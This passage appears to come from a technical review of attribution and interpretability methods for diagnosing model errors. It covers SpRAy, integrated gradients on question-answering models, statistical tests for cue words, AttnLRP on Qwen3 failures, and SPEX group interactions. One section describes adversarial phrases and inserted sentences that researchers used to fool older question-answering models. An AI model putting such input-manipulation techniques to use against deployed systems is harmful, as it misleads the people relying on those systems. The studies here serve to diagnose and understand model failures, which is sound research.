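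Real groups usually overlap a little. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the two pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one is exactly zero, but the jump after the second value still indicates two groups. SpRAy looks for such a jump, called an eigengap, in the eigenvalues of a normalised version of the matrix.

SpRAy found four groups of horse pictures for the Fisher vector classifier. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the copyright tag in the other two, one of portrait pictures and one of landscape pictures. The same analysis found no such separation in the photographs themselves or in the neural network's heatmaps, so the groups reflected how this classifier worked and not just which pictures looked alike.

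Both classifiers did better on pictures with hurdles, but according to the heatmaps, only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles. The network responded to the horses, which photographers tended to catch from the front in mid-jump when there was a hurdle. The error rates alone would have suggested that both classifiers used the hurdles.

SpRAy also revealed that the neural network had learned to use plain strips of sky at the image border as a sign of an aeroplane, which people had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network needed square images, so the software filled the space around each photograph by copying the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes, this often produced the strips of sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the network's reliance on them by filling the space differently. Random noise reduced the aeroplane score the most, while sky-blue strips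 reduced it far less.

A recent test of the method was less encouraging. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built sets of 1,000 images in which an irrelevant feature nearly always accompanied one of the classes. They used SpRAy to identify which images had the feature. SpRAy worked well when the feature was background brightness. When it was watermark opacity, only 6 of the 30 images that SpRAy assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. In a hair-colour task where the irrelevant feature was gender, they could not obtain usable groups.

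Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps. They tried many settings and knew which feature to look for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge would get the same results. In two cases the visible groups reflected something else, such as a black bar across some medical images. The test was hard because the rare groups contained only ten images each, but a misconception that affects few prompts would be just as hard to find.

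Heatmaps of text are harder to compare than heatmaps of photographs. The bottom left corner is in the same place in every photograph, but the tenth words of two questions usually have nothing to do with each other. Before a program can compare text heatmaps, someone has to convert them to a common format, such as one score for every word in the vocabulary.

### Questions about images

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018), the founding study for question answering, relied on counting words. It examined three models, which answered questions about images, tables and passages of text. It used integrated gradients with an empty question as the baseline and left the image or table unchanged, so the scores measured only the effect of the question.

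The image model chose among 3,000 possible answers and was right 61.1% of the time. It correctly answered "very" to the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", but few of the question's words had high attribution scores. It also answered "very" when asked how spherical the bricks were, or how fast they were speaking.

To see how few words the model needed, Mudrakarta and colleagues counted how often each word had the top attribution score, then deleted all but the words that had it most often from every question. The model kept 44.3% of its original accuracy when every question was empty, and more than half when "color" was the only word kept, which still left many questions empty. Most of the remaining accuracy therefore came from guessing based on the image, and "color" added only a little.

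The words that next most often received the highest attribution were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". Mudrakarta and colleagues suspected that the model used such words to determine the type of answer, such as a colour or a number, and then picked an answer of that type to suit the image. If so, changing the subject of a question should often leave the answer unchanged, and adding an irrelevant "many" should cause errors.

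They tested the subject by replacing it with nouns that consistently got low scores, such as "tweet", "childhood" and "copyrights". On average, 75.6% of the answers that had been correct stayed the same, although the new questions made little sense. They also put short phrases in front of the questions. Some phrases contained words with high scores, and others served as controls:

| Phrase added before the question | Type | Accuracy |
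|---|---|---|
| None | Original questions | 61.1% |
| "in not a lot of words" | High-scoring words | 35.5% |
| "in not many words" | High-scoring words | 32.5% |
| "what is the answer to" | High-scoring words | 31.7% |
| "tell me" | Control | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | Control | 55.7% |
| "answer this for me" | Control | 49.8% |

If a question counts as failed when any of the three phrases makes the model answer it wrongly, the high-scoring phrases cut accuracy to 19%, a drop of 42 percentage points. The harmless control phrases cut it to 46.9%, a drop of 14 points. Without the controls, the whole 42-point drop could have been wrongly attributed to the high-scoring words.

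The high-scoring phrases were longer on average, which might have made them more disruptive. But length can't be the whole explanation, because "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words and their results differ by 17 points. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three handwritten phrases of each type.

### Questions about tables and passages

The table model, Neural Programmer, turned each question into a short program of four operations and ran it on the table. It answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. Because the program was visible, Mudrakarta and colleagues could calculate which words led to each operation, which gave them more specific hypotheses than the final answers would have.

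For "which nation earned the most gold medals", the program used an operation called "first", which picks the top row. The word "gold" made the program more likely to choose this operation, and "most" made it less likely. The answer was correct only because the table listed the countries in order of gold medals. Accuracy fell to 23% on a version of the data with altered tables, which penalises reliance on row order.

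Other operations depended on words that should not matter. In "what ethnicity is at the top", the word "at" led the model to choose an operation called "next", and deleting "at" produced a wrong answer. Deleting such filler words from all the questions lowered accuracy to 28.5%.

The researchers also wrote four phrases containing irrelevant triggers, such as "if its all the same", and added them before or after the questions. Together these cut accuracy to 3.3%, compared with 27.1% for two control phrases. The comparison is slightly unfair, since four phrases have more chances than two to cause a wrong answer. But accuracy was also lower with each of the four phrases individually (10.0% to 23.5%) than with either control (29.5% to 32.3%).

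One finding comes close to a full diagnosis of a misconception. When the question was empty, the model still produced a program, and column names such as "gold", "silver" and "rank" often led to a program that ignored the last row. This is usually sensible because medal tables often end with a row of totals, but if a table has no totals, the model removes a real country. We can therefore use the class of inputs and the cue to predict which answers will be wrong, though Mudrakarta and colleagues did not test that prediction separately.

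The third model searched a passage for the answer to a question. Other researchers had already fooled such models by adding a misleading sentence to the passage. Mudrakarta and colleagues analysed 1,000 of these attacks, of which 508 had succeeded. The success rate was 37% when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that had a high attribution score in the question, and 60% otherwise.

For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", adding "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" did not fool the model, but "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi" did. Putting high-scoring nouns back in this way repaired several failed attacks. The scores may not account for all of the difference between 37% and 60%, because a sentence that keeps these nouns also resembles the question more closely.

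All three models are now obsolete, and we can't infer anything about current systems from their particular triggers. Researchers still use the same workflow, though. They compute attributions for many answers, form a hypothesis about the cue, and change the input to test it. The attributions help them form the hypothesis, and most of the evidence comes from how the model answers the changed inputs.

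### A follow-up on questions from blind users

*Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (Halbe, 2020) applied this workflow to VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind people asked about photographs they had taken. The questions are conversational, so an opening like "answer this for me" is realistic. VizWiz was too small to rank words reliably, so Halbe calculated total and average scores with another model on a larger set of ordinary questions. Among content-free words, "what", "many", "is", "this" and "how" scored highest.

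Halbe then added phrases to the VizWiz questions. The most damaging opening phrase lowered the accuracy of Pythia, a leading model at the time, from 53% to 38%, close to its 35% with empty questions. Pythia labelled 97% of the questions unanswerable, up from 58%. In another example, a model answered "1" when asked "in not many words what is the color of this fruit?", which is consistent with it treating "many" as a request for a number.

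These results are harder to interpret than the earlier ones because Halbe used no control phrases. "Answer this for me", which was a control in 2018, was one of the attacks here and lowered Pythia's accuracy to 46%. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from adding any phrase at all.

Halbe also reported tests that the models passed. When swapping in low-scoring words changed a question's meaning, the models usually answered "unanswerable", whereas the 2018 model had mostly kept its old answer. Pythia labelled more than 90% of absurd questions unanswerable. Two models can therefore be sensitive to the same words but differ in how much they ignore the rest of the question.

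### Why correct answers are needed

Words that often rank highest in failures may be words the model relies on all the time. Suppose "how many" has the top score in 25 of 50 failures on addition problems, and also in 25 of 50 correct answers. The model relies on the phrase to the same extent whether it succeeds or fails, so the phrase doesn't explain the failures.

The correct answers have to come from similar problems. Three choices matter in particular:

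- **They should contain the suspected cue.** If most of the failures mention "left" and few of the correct answers do, "left" will rank top more often among the failures just because it is there more often.
- **The suspected rule should give a wrong answer on them.** In "Eight birds sat on a branch and three left. How many remain?", subtracting is correct. A model that subtracts whenever it sees "left" would get this right, and "left" might well have the top score. Including such problems would hide the misconception, much as correctly labelled horses hid the copyright tag.
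- **The heatmaps should explain the same quantity.** In both groups, the target should be the logit of the difference minus the logit of the sum. If the researcher explained whichever answer the model gave, high scores would mean a push towards subtraction in one group and towards addition in the other.

A suitable comparison group would therefore be correct answers to addition problems that mention "left", with similar lengths and numbers.

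Even this comparison has a built-in bias. The target is positive when the model prefers the difference and negative when it prefers the sum. With methods whose scores add up to the target, such as integrated gradients with a baseline near zero, the total score must be higher among the failures, so some words will score higher there whatever the cause. A common cause becomes more likely if the same word scores higher in problem after problem.

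Very small samples make it easy to skip the comparison. San Joaquin and Skubacz (2022), in *Applying Multilingual Models to Question Answering (QA)*, a university course report, used integrated gradients on a model that classified whether a text answered a question. They looked at five examples of each prediction and noticed that full stops and commas mattered for "answerable". Replacing these with question marks and dashes reduced the model's confidence. But they reported no control edit, and swapping all the full stops and commas in a text might lower its confidence for many other reasons.

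### Testing many words at once

Suppose the researcher has chosen a good comparison group and finds that "left" has the top score in 20 of the 50 failures and 10 of the 50 correct answers. The rates are 40% and 20%, or 30% overall. A standard test divides the gap by the amount it would typically vary by chance:

z = (0.40 − 0.20) / √(0.30 × 0.70 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 2.2.

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03. If "left" were equally likely to rank top in both groups, a gap this large would appear in about 3% of such comparisons. (An exact test, which is safer with small samples, gives about 0.05. If each failure has its own matched partner, the researcher should use a test for paired data.)

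A p-value of 0.03 would be modest evidence if the researcher had suspected "left" from the start. But suppose the researcher compared 20 candidate words and picked "left" because it had the largest gap. Even if none of the words were a cue, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower would be

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46,

treating the 20 tests as independent. Finding one such word is about as surprising as a coin landing heads.

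The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For 20 words the threshold becomes 0.0025, and the p-value for "left" is well above it. "Left" could still be the cue, since 50 failures may be too few to show it. With 150 failures and 150 correct answers at the same rates, the p-value would be about 0.0002, which is below the threshold. Alternatively, the researcher could test only "left" on fresh problems, with no need to correct for the other 19 words.

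The number of tests should include those left out of the final write-up. A researcher who tries 20 words with three attribution methods and two baselines has made 120 comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0004. That threshold is stricter than necessary because different methods often give similar scores, but ignoring the extra attempts would be worse.

Corrections become much larger when every word in the vocabulary is a candidate. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, looked for words that give away the answer in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with three possible labels. They tested words in the data, not attribution scores, but the statistical problem is the same. For each word they calculated

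z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p̂ is the share of the word's n occurrences that come with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, here one third. They applied a Bonferroni correction for 28,000 words, which requires a z of about 5.

Ranking words by share alone is misleading because it ignores how often each word occurs. A word that occurs three times, always with the same label, has a share of 100% and would lead the ranking, but its z is only 2.4. A word that occurs 10,000 times and has the label 36% of the time would rank much lower, yet its z is 5.7. Some of the strongest results in SNLI were for common words such as "for", "to" and "there". Ranking words by average attribution score has the same weakness, so each average should come with the number of times the word occurred.

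A statistically clear difference can still be too small to matter, especially in large datasets. Gardner and colleagues therefore gave models single words as input to check whether the models had learned the patterns. A model trained on SNLI gave the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with a high z than for words with a low z. On RTE, a similar task, the difference for another model was only 2 points. *CKBP v2* (2023) applied the same test to a collection of commonsense statements and flagged 83 of 3,852 words, but concluded that these words were too infrequent to affect the evaluation much.

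The size of the effect matters for the bench problems too. If the rates of 40% and 20% held up in a larger sample, "left" would have the top score in about 20 of every 50 failures, compared with the 10 expected from its rate among correct answers. Fixing the model's response to "left" might then correct the 10 extra failures and leave most of the other 40 wrong.

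## What does attribution reveal about the failures of current language models?

Recent language models write longer answers than the question-answering systems of 2018, and their mistakes are harder to locate. Tan and colleagues applied attribution to 926 failures on four common benchmarks by models from Qwen3, a recent open-weight family. They explained each failure with a contrastive heatmap from AttnLRP. Limited computing power restricted them to small versions, with at most 8 billion parameters.

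| Benchmark | Task | Model that failed | Average input | Failures | Usable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 54 tokens | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent in simulated apps | Qwen3-4B | 12,374 tokens | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Solving mathematics problems | Qwen3-0.6B | 116 tokens | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing short programs | Qwen3-0.6B | 169 tokens | 270 | 19.6% |

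These shares come to about 196 usable failures, or 21% of the total.

### Choosing the two tokens

To find the first wrong token, the team collected proposals from four language models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and people checked the cases where at least two proposals agreed. On MATH, at least two models picked the same token in 56% of cases, and tokens within three of each other in 88%.

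Being three tokens off matters little for finding a mistake, but it matters for attribution. In the Shakespearean itinerary, Qwen3-0.6B wrote the forbidden comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". A heatmap computed one word too early would explain why the model chose "halls", a choice unrelated to the ban on commas.

To choose the right token, the team took the highest-ranked of the model's ten most likely alternatives that would improve the answer. If none did, they tried the ten most likely tokens of a larger Qwen3 model, and if those failed too, they chose one by hand. Most of the losses occurred at this step, because the replacement also had to put the model back on a correct path. The team found no suitable replacement for about two thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2, and for more than a third on MATH and EvalPlus. On EvalPlus, they also failed to identify the first wrong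 token in 43% of cases.

The usable cases are therefore near misses, in which changing one token let the model finish correctly. Suppose a model writes "5 − 3" for the bench question, and someone changes the minus sign to a plus. If the model then answers correctly, the failure is usable. If it continues with "but some people left, so we subtract", the failure is excluded, even though this response is stronger evidence of a misconception. As a result, firmly held false rules may be under-represented among the 196 cases.

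The exact choice of replacement seems to matter less. Tan and colleagues tried three other replacements for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that contributed most to the error stayed the same.

### What the heatmaps showed

Two annotators sorted the usable failures by whether the heatmap revealed a likely cause. Where it didn't, they looked at an attribution graph, which traces how the scores pass between layers. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heatmap alone was enough in most cases. In a set of 57 failures from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, it was enough in 34.

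Failures in mathematics were much harder to explain. Even with the graphs, the annotators could describe a failure pattern in only 5 of 16 sampled MATH failures, compared with 18 of 21 on IFEval. In one MATH case, the push towards the wrong token came overwhelmingly from biases inside the model, especially the beginning-of-text marker, and hardly at all from the reasoning in its context. A heatmap that leaves out special tokens can't show such a cause.

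When the annotators saw a pattern, on all four benchmarks it was most often that the model gave too little weight to relevant tokens. In a set of 20 IFEval failures, 14 involved only underweighting, 1 involved only overweighting and 5 involved both. The ignored ban on commas is a typical example of underweighting.

Overweighting was more common in programming and agent tasks. One EvalPlus problem was to write a function that returns the even digits between two numbers, a and b, in ascending order. An example in the prompt showed that the function must also work when a is the larger number, so a correct loop has to start from the smaller number. Qwen3-0.6B started its loop from a. In its heatmap, "(a" in the function's first line had a high score, while the same token contributed much less in Qwen3-8B.

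This suggests that the small model was copying from the first line, a more specific hypothesis than "overweights irrelevant tokens". If it is right, changing the first line to list b before a should make the model start its loop from b.

### Do people read the heatmaps in the same way?

The categories depend on human judgement, and the two annotators often disagreed at first. They chose the same outcome (visible in the heatmap, visible only in the graph, or not visible) for 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. They agreed on the failure pattern (underweighting, overweighting or both) for 39% in IFEval, 40% in MATH and 58% in EvalPlus.

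These figures are low even compared with guessing. Suppose two people assigned labels at random in the proportions found for the 20 IFEval cases, which were 70%, 5% and 25%. They would agree in

0.70² + 0.05² + 0.25² ≈ 56%

of cases. The annotators agreed on 7 of 18.

They then discussed their definitions, and agreement on another set of EvalPlus cases rose to 88% for outcomes and 83% for patterns. The main results use labels made after this discussion, but the team measured the improvement only on programming failures. The 83% figure comes from only 24 cases and has a 95% confidence interval of 64–93%. Even good agreement would show only that two people can apply the same definitions, since both could misread a heatmap in the same way.

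### Masking the highest-scoring tokens

Masking tokens provides evidence that doesn't depend on a reader's interpretation. On 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked tokens in order of their attribution scores until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. They compared AttnLRP with the version of LRP that treats attention weights as fixed, and with plain gradients.

| Method | Average tokens masked | Errors removed |
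|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| LRP with fixed attention weights | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradients | 3.7 | 96.7% |

The ranking suggests that both LRP methods find influential tokens more efficiently than gradients do. But the comparison doesn't include how many randomly chosen tokens would have had the same effect, so it is hard to judge how good 1.7 tokens is. Masking "halls", for instance, might well stop the model from writing a comma next, regardless of how it processed the ban. The test also counts an error as removed when any other token becomes the top prediction, even if that token is wrong too.

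A more basic limitation is that the test masks tokens that pushed towards the error, whereas the most common diagnosis was that some token pushed too weakly against it. Masking a neglected instruction can't strengthen it, so a suitable test would repeat the ban on commas or move it closer to the answer, and check whether the comma disappears. Repeating an unrelated sentence of similar length could serve as a control.

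Tan and colleagues also compared the methods' heatmaps for the itinerary. Gradients gave the highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while both LRP methods emphasised "not allowed" and "commas". The researchers took this as a sign that gradients were less faithful here. But if the small model ignored the ban on commas, a faithful heatmap should give those words little weight, so preferring the heatmaps that highlight them means judging by plausibility rather than faithfulness.

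The emphasis on "commas" is also hard to reconcile with the diagnosis of underweighting. The two are easiest to reconcile if mentioning commas made the model more likely to write one. A ban that backfires would need a different fix from one the model ignores. Deleting the sentence that bans commas would help to tell which happened, because the comma should become less likely if the ban backfired and stay about as likely if the model ignored it.

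### From an ignored instruction to a false rule

Even a correct finding that the model underweighted "commas" doesn't amount to a misconception, because several rules would fit the itinerary equally well:

| Possible rule | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model ignores bans on punctuation | It also writes forbidden semicolons, but avoids forbidden words |
| The model ignores bans of any kind | It writes forbidden words as well |
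| The model neglects the last sentence of a prompt | It obeys the ban when the ban comes first |
| The model always puts a comma after an opening phrase | It obeys the ban elsewhere in the text |

A few dozen new prompts could distinguish between these possibilities. The heatmap helps by drawing attention to the ban, but it can't show which rule is right, because all four involve a low score for the same word.

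Low scores can also occur when nothing is wrong. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) points out that a requirement in a programming prompt can score close to zero either because the model ignored it or because the model would have satisfied it anyway. A model asked to "write clearly and use no commas" might produce a short sentence without commas whether or not it had read the instruction about commas. Tan and colleagues analysed only Qwen3-0.6B's failures and did not compare them with correct answers, so we can't tell whether low scores explain the failures.

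The team also checked whether their patterns depended on the model answering immediately. Qwen3 has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before the answer, and they had switched this off for every benchmark except GAIA2. With thinking on, 16 of 21 IFEval cases kept the same labels. In one case the output never ended, and in the other four the first wrong token or its replacement changed. Underweighting alone remained the most common pattern, at 58% of cases compared with 70% without thinking. This is reassuring for short instructions, though 21 cases are too few to detect moderate changes.

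### Do larger models improve for the right reason?

A larger model may correct an error because it understands the instruction better, or because it has different tendencies that happen to produce the right answer. Tan and colleagues hoped attribution could distinguish these explanations. They gave the text from Qwen3-0.6B's IFEval failures to Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and compared the logits of the same two tokens. In most cases, the larger models gave the correct token the higher logit.

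The team then divided each text into the instruction (such as the ban on commas), the rest of the request, and the answer so far, and added up the scores in each segment. On average, the instructions did not push against the errors in Qwen3-0.6B, but they clearly did in the larger models. The scores for the other two segments also shifted towards the right token. In the cases that stayed wrong, the scores were almost the same for all three sizes. The team concluded that larger models make "genuine improvements".

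Part of this result follows from arithmetic, as it does when researchers compare failures with correct answers. AttnLRP's scores add up approximately to the contrastive target, so the total must fall whenever a larger model corrects an error, whatever the reason. Only the way the change is spread over the segments carries extra information. In the following invented example, both larger models correct the small model's error:

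| | Instruction | Rest of request | Answer so far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Larger model A | −4 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Larger model B | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −2 |

In model A, the whole improvement comes from the instruction, as expected if the model has learned to obey the ban. Model B is harder to interpret. It may just write in a style with fewer commas, or it may have learned the ban, since AttnLRP splits the credit when an instruction takes effect only in combination with other words. The corrected cases look more like model B, because all three segments contribute to the right token.

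The choice of cases also favours the larger models. Qwen3-0.6B got every case wrong by a clear margin, so almost any other model would do better on average, including a retrained model of the same size (regression to the mean). When the small model's own top ten contained no suitable replacement, the team could also take one from Qwen3-1.7B's top ten, which made the larger model more likely to favour that replacement. A fairer comparison would also include failures by the larger models and check how often Qwen3-0.6B gets those right.

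A counterfactual edit would test the reason more directly by changing the suspected cause and leaving the rest of the task intact. If Qwen3-4B avoids the comma because of the ban, it should write commas again when the prompt says commas are welcome. If it writes " and" in both cases, its output under the ban is right for the wrong reason.

### Changes during training

The same questions apply to a second comparison, of one model at different stages of training. Olmo-3-7B-Think is an open model whose developers released intermediate versions. Tan and colleagues collected its IFEval failures after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example responses. They then tested the same cases on later versions, including versions trained on pairs of better and worse responses and versions trained with rewards for answers that a program can check.

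The preference for the wrong tokens declined steadily. The scores changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, with another large change between steps 8,000 and 10,000. Both changes occurred mainly in the request and the answer so far, while the instruction's scores moved more gradually. Training on response pairs moved the scores for all three segments further towards the right token. The final stage changed little, perhaps because it concentrates on multi-step reasoning, or because earlier training had already corrected most of these errors.

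Tan and colleagues interpret the early shift as the model attending more to the task and relying less on continuing its own text. But they selected the failures at step 1,000, so regression to the mean would produce a sharp improvement immediately afterwards. Regression to the mean can't account for the later jump between steps 8,000 and 10,000, which is better evidence that something changed in the model, although the scores don't show what it learned.

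Such monitoring could still help developers. If a later version starts to fail again and the scores for the instruction move back towards zero, they would know which part of the prompt to edit in their tests.

### Words that act together

A heatmap scores each word separately, so it can't show that two words have their effect only as a pair. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) give the example of a film review that praises an actor whose performance "never fails to impress". "Never" and "fails" are both negative on their own, but together they form a double negative that makes the review positive. Methods that score single words attribute the positive sentiment to each word separately.

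SPEX scores groups of words. It runs the model on many copies of the prompt with different words masked, and describes the output as a sum of terms, one for each possible group:

f(m) = Σ F(k) × (−1)^(number of words from group k that copy m keeps).

This Fourier representation breaks the model's output into groups of words, much as an ordinary Fourier transform breaks a sound into frequencies. F(k) is the strength of group k.

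The bench question shows how it works. Let a equal −1 when "left" is present and +1 when it is masked, and define b for "how many" and c for "in total" in the same way. The contrastive target 4AB − C then becomes

0.5 − a − b + ab + 0.5c.

The term ab belongs to the pair "left" and "how many". The other invented model, with the target 2A + 2B − C, has the same Shapley values, but its Fourier representation is

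1.5 − a − b + 0.5c,

without the ab term. The representation therefore detects the interaction that the Shapley values conceal.

With three phrases there are only eight possible groups. In a prompt of 100 words, there are about 79 million groups of up to five words, and measuring each one separately is impossible. SPEX relies on two regularities that researchers have observed in trained networks. Only a few groups have a strong effect, and those groups are usually small. It finds them as follows:

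1. The program chooses a batch of masks, partly at random, so that a calculation on the model's outputs sorts all the possible groups into 256 buckets and gives the total strength in each. Because strong groups are rare, most of them end up in a bucket with no other strong group.
2. It runs further batches in which it flips the masks of certain words, hiding them where they were visible and showing them where they were hidden. A group's term changes sign if the group contains an odd number of flipped words.
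3. The pattern of sign changes reveals which words are in the group. For the ab term, flipping "left" changes the sign, flipping "how many" changes it too, and flipping "in total" does not.
4. The program subtracts the groups it has identified, which can leave other strong groups alone in their buckets, and repeats the search.

SPEX flips many words at once, in patterns taken from an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver repair a garbled message. The number of batches therefore grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length, whereas flipping one word at a time would require a batch for every word. The search can also tolerate some noise from weaker groups.

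Kang and colleagues tested whether the groups SPEX recovered could predict a model's output under new random masks. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score single words. They also applied it to questions that require information from several sentences. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest group of three was exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary. SPEX can fail if a model's behaviour depends on very many groups, and people still have to work out what each group means.

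### The altered trolley problem

Kang and colleagues used SPEX to investigate an error that GPT-4o mini, a closed model from 2024, made on an altered trolley problem. In the original problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and pulling a lever would divert it towards one person. In the altered version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever could only strain your muscles. The model had to say whether it was true or false that you should not pull the lever. The right answer is "true", but GPT-4o mini answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

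Kang and colleagues measured the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", and masked words by replacing them with a placeholder for an unknown word. According to Shapley values estimated with SHAP, the two occurrences of "trolley" contributed most to the wrong answer. SPEX found that "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley" together pushed strongly towards the wrong answer. These words are typical of the original puzzle, and Kang and colleagues suggested that the model may have overfitted to it.

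The puzzle's 47 words form nearly 180,000 possible groups of four, so the fact that such a recognisable group stood out is some evidence for this explanation. Still, a reader who knows the trolley problem would have guessed the explanation without attribution, so the agreement could mean only that the explanation is plausible.

*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment that provides better evidence. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. Someone who relied on the single-word scores would have changed the wrong thing.

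The result also complicates the idea of a four-word trigger, because an error that required all four words should have disappeared when only "trolley" was changed. The words may be overlapping cues, so that "pulling" and "lever" keep the puzzle recognisable without "trolley". Or "tram" may preserve part of the cue, whereas the placeholder in the original experiment removed it completely. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would help to decide between these explanations. Replacing four other words, such as "runaway", "people", "track" and "direction", would test whether changing any four words corrects the answer.

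Of the failures discussed so far, this example comes closest to a diagnosed misconception in a widely used language model. It suggests a rule: the model answers the famous version of a puzzle when the wording is familiar enough. The rule predicts how the model would answer other altered puzzles, and the edits changed the answer in the expected direction. But the evidence comes from one puzzle and one old model, so it illustrates the method without showing how common the error is or how often SPEX would find its cause.

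### Finding groups with fewer runs

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for an input with 100 parts, which is a lot for one explanation and impractical for hundreds of failures. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) noticed that when a large group of parts matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too, and *ProxySPEX* uses this to reduce the number of runs roughly tenfold. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the subgroups formed by removing one member from a top-ranked group were also among the strongest groups. The bench question has this structure too, since a and b have their own terms alongside ab.

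ProxySPEX masks words at random and trains a set of decision trees to predict the model's output from which words remain. Each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. A tree for the bench question might first check whether "left" is present and then, only if it is, whether "how many" is present. Such trees learn nested groups from relatively few examples. A known formula then converts the trees into the Fourier representation, where about 200 terms were enough to keep nearly all of the accuracy.

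The trees work less well when a group matters but its members have no effect individually. They also only approximate the language model, so if they predict its outputs poorly, the groups may describe the trees instead of the model. Researchers can check how well the trees predict those outputs on masks not used to train them. At about 2,000 runs per prompt, 50 failures would take about 100,000 runs, so it makes sense to use single-word scores first and look for groups in the failures those scores don't explain.

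### Are the groups stable?

A group of words that affects a model's answer under one prompt format may not have the same effect under another. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 50 open models with up to 72 billion parameters in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They measured the effects of word groups in multiple-choice questions, then made trivial format changes, such as changing the capitalization or separators.

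One question asked which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" made the model switch from the right answer to a wrong one. The effect of the pair "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the effect of the group "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

The effects of groups often changed even when the answer stayed the same. In individual examples of this kind, 60–80% of the influential groups had effects that changed sign, more than doubled, or fell by more than half. Large groups changed the most. Effects were steadier in larger models, in models fine-tuned on instructions, and when the prompt included a worked example. But even the steadiest model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27 on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2, the same score as a group whose effect became about 4.5 times as strong.

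Some of this instability may come from how Qin and colleagues measured the groups. Their main formula defines a group's effect as what its words add when all are present, beyond the effects of the smaller groups within it. For four words, it adds and subtracts the outputs for 16 masked prompts, so small fluctuations can accumulate. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier representation partly to avoid this problem. The trolley group also came from one wording and format, and four words is a fairly large group. Repeating the analysis with a few trivial format changes would show whether the same words keep appearing.

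### Larger and closed models

Interactions found in a small model may not hold in a larger one. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) calculated exact Shapley values for five components of the instructions given to AI agents, which is feasible because five components have only 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The interference between components reversed between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. A diagnosis made on a Qwen3 model of the sizes Tan and colleagues studied would therefore need retesting on any larger model.

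Outsiders can study a closed model only by changing the prompt and watching the output. They can ask the model to explain its answer, but *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that this produces a justification and doesn't isolate the words that influenced the answer.

Random sampling can also distort attribution scores. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) finds that the implementation determines which of the Shapley value's mathematical guarantees still hold when a model's output varies between runs. One of these guarantees is that a word with no effect scores zero. But if a model answers 2 in one run and 8 in the next, an irrelevant word can receive a large score just because it happened to be missing from one of the prompts. The trolley experiment reduced this problem by using the probabilities of "True"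 and "False" instead of sampled answers. Where a service doesn't provide probabilities, researchers can rerun the unchanged prompt several times and disregard any score no larger than the variation between those runs.

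## What does attribution to features inside the model add?

An input score can show that a word affected the answer without showing how the model interpreted it. In the bench question, "left" could score highly because the model interprets it as "remaining", or because the model subtracts the number on the other bench from the number on the left bench. Both would produce the answer 2 and highlight "left" in red. To distinguish between such possibilities, researchers apply the same calculations to units inside the model and label each unit with a description in ordinary language.

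### Scoring a neuron

A neuron is a small unit of the network that computes one number, its activation, for each token. Gradient times input can score a neuron as it scores a word, with the activation as the input. The invented bench model had the target 4AB − C, where A stood for "left", B for "how many" and C for "in total". If one neuron computes AB, it is active only when both phrases are present. The target is then 4n − C, where n is the neuron's activation, and the neuron scores 1 × 4 = 4. The word-level methods either split these 4 points between the two phrases or counted them twice, while the neuron's score counts them once, where the phrases combine. If the neuron usually fires on text about what remains after a loss, that is a reason to think the model read "left" as "remaining".

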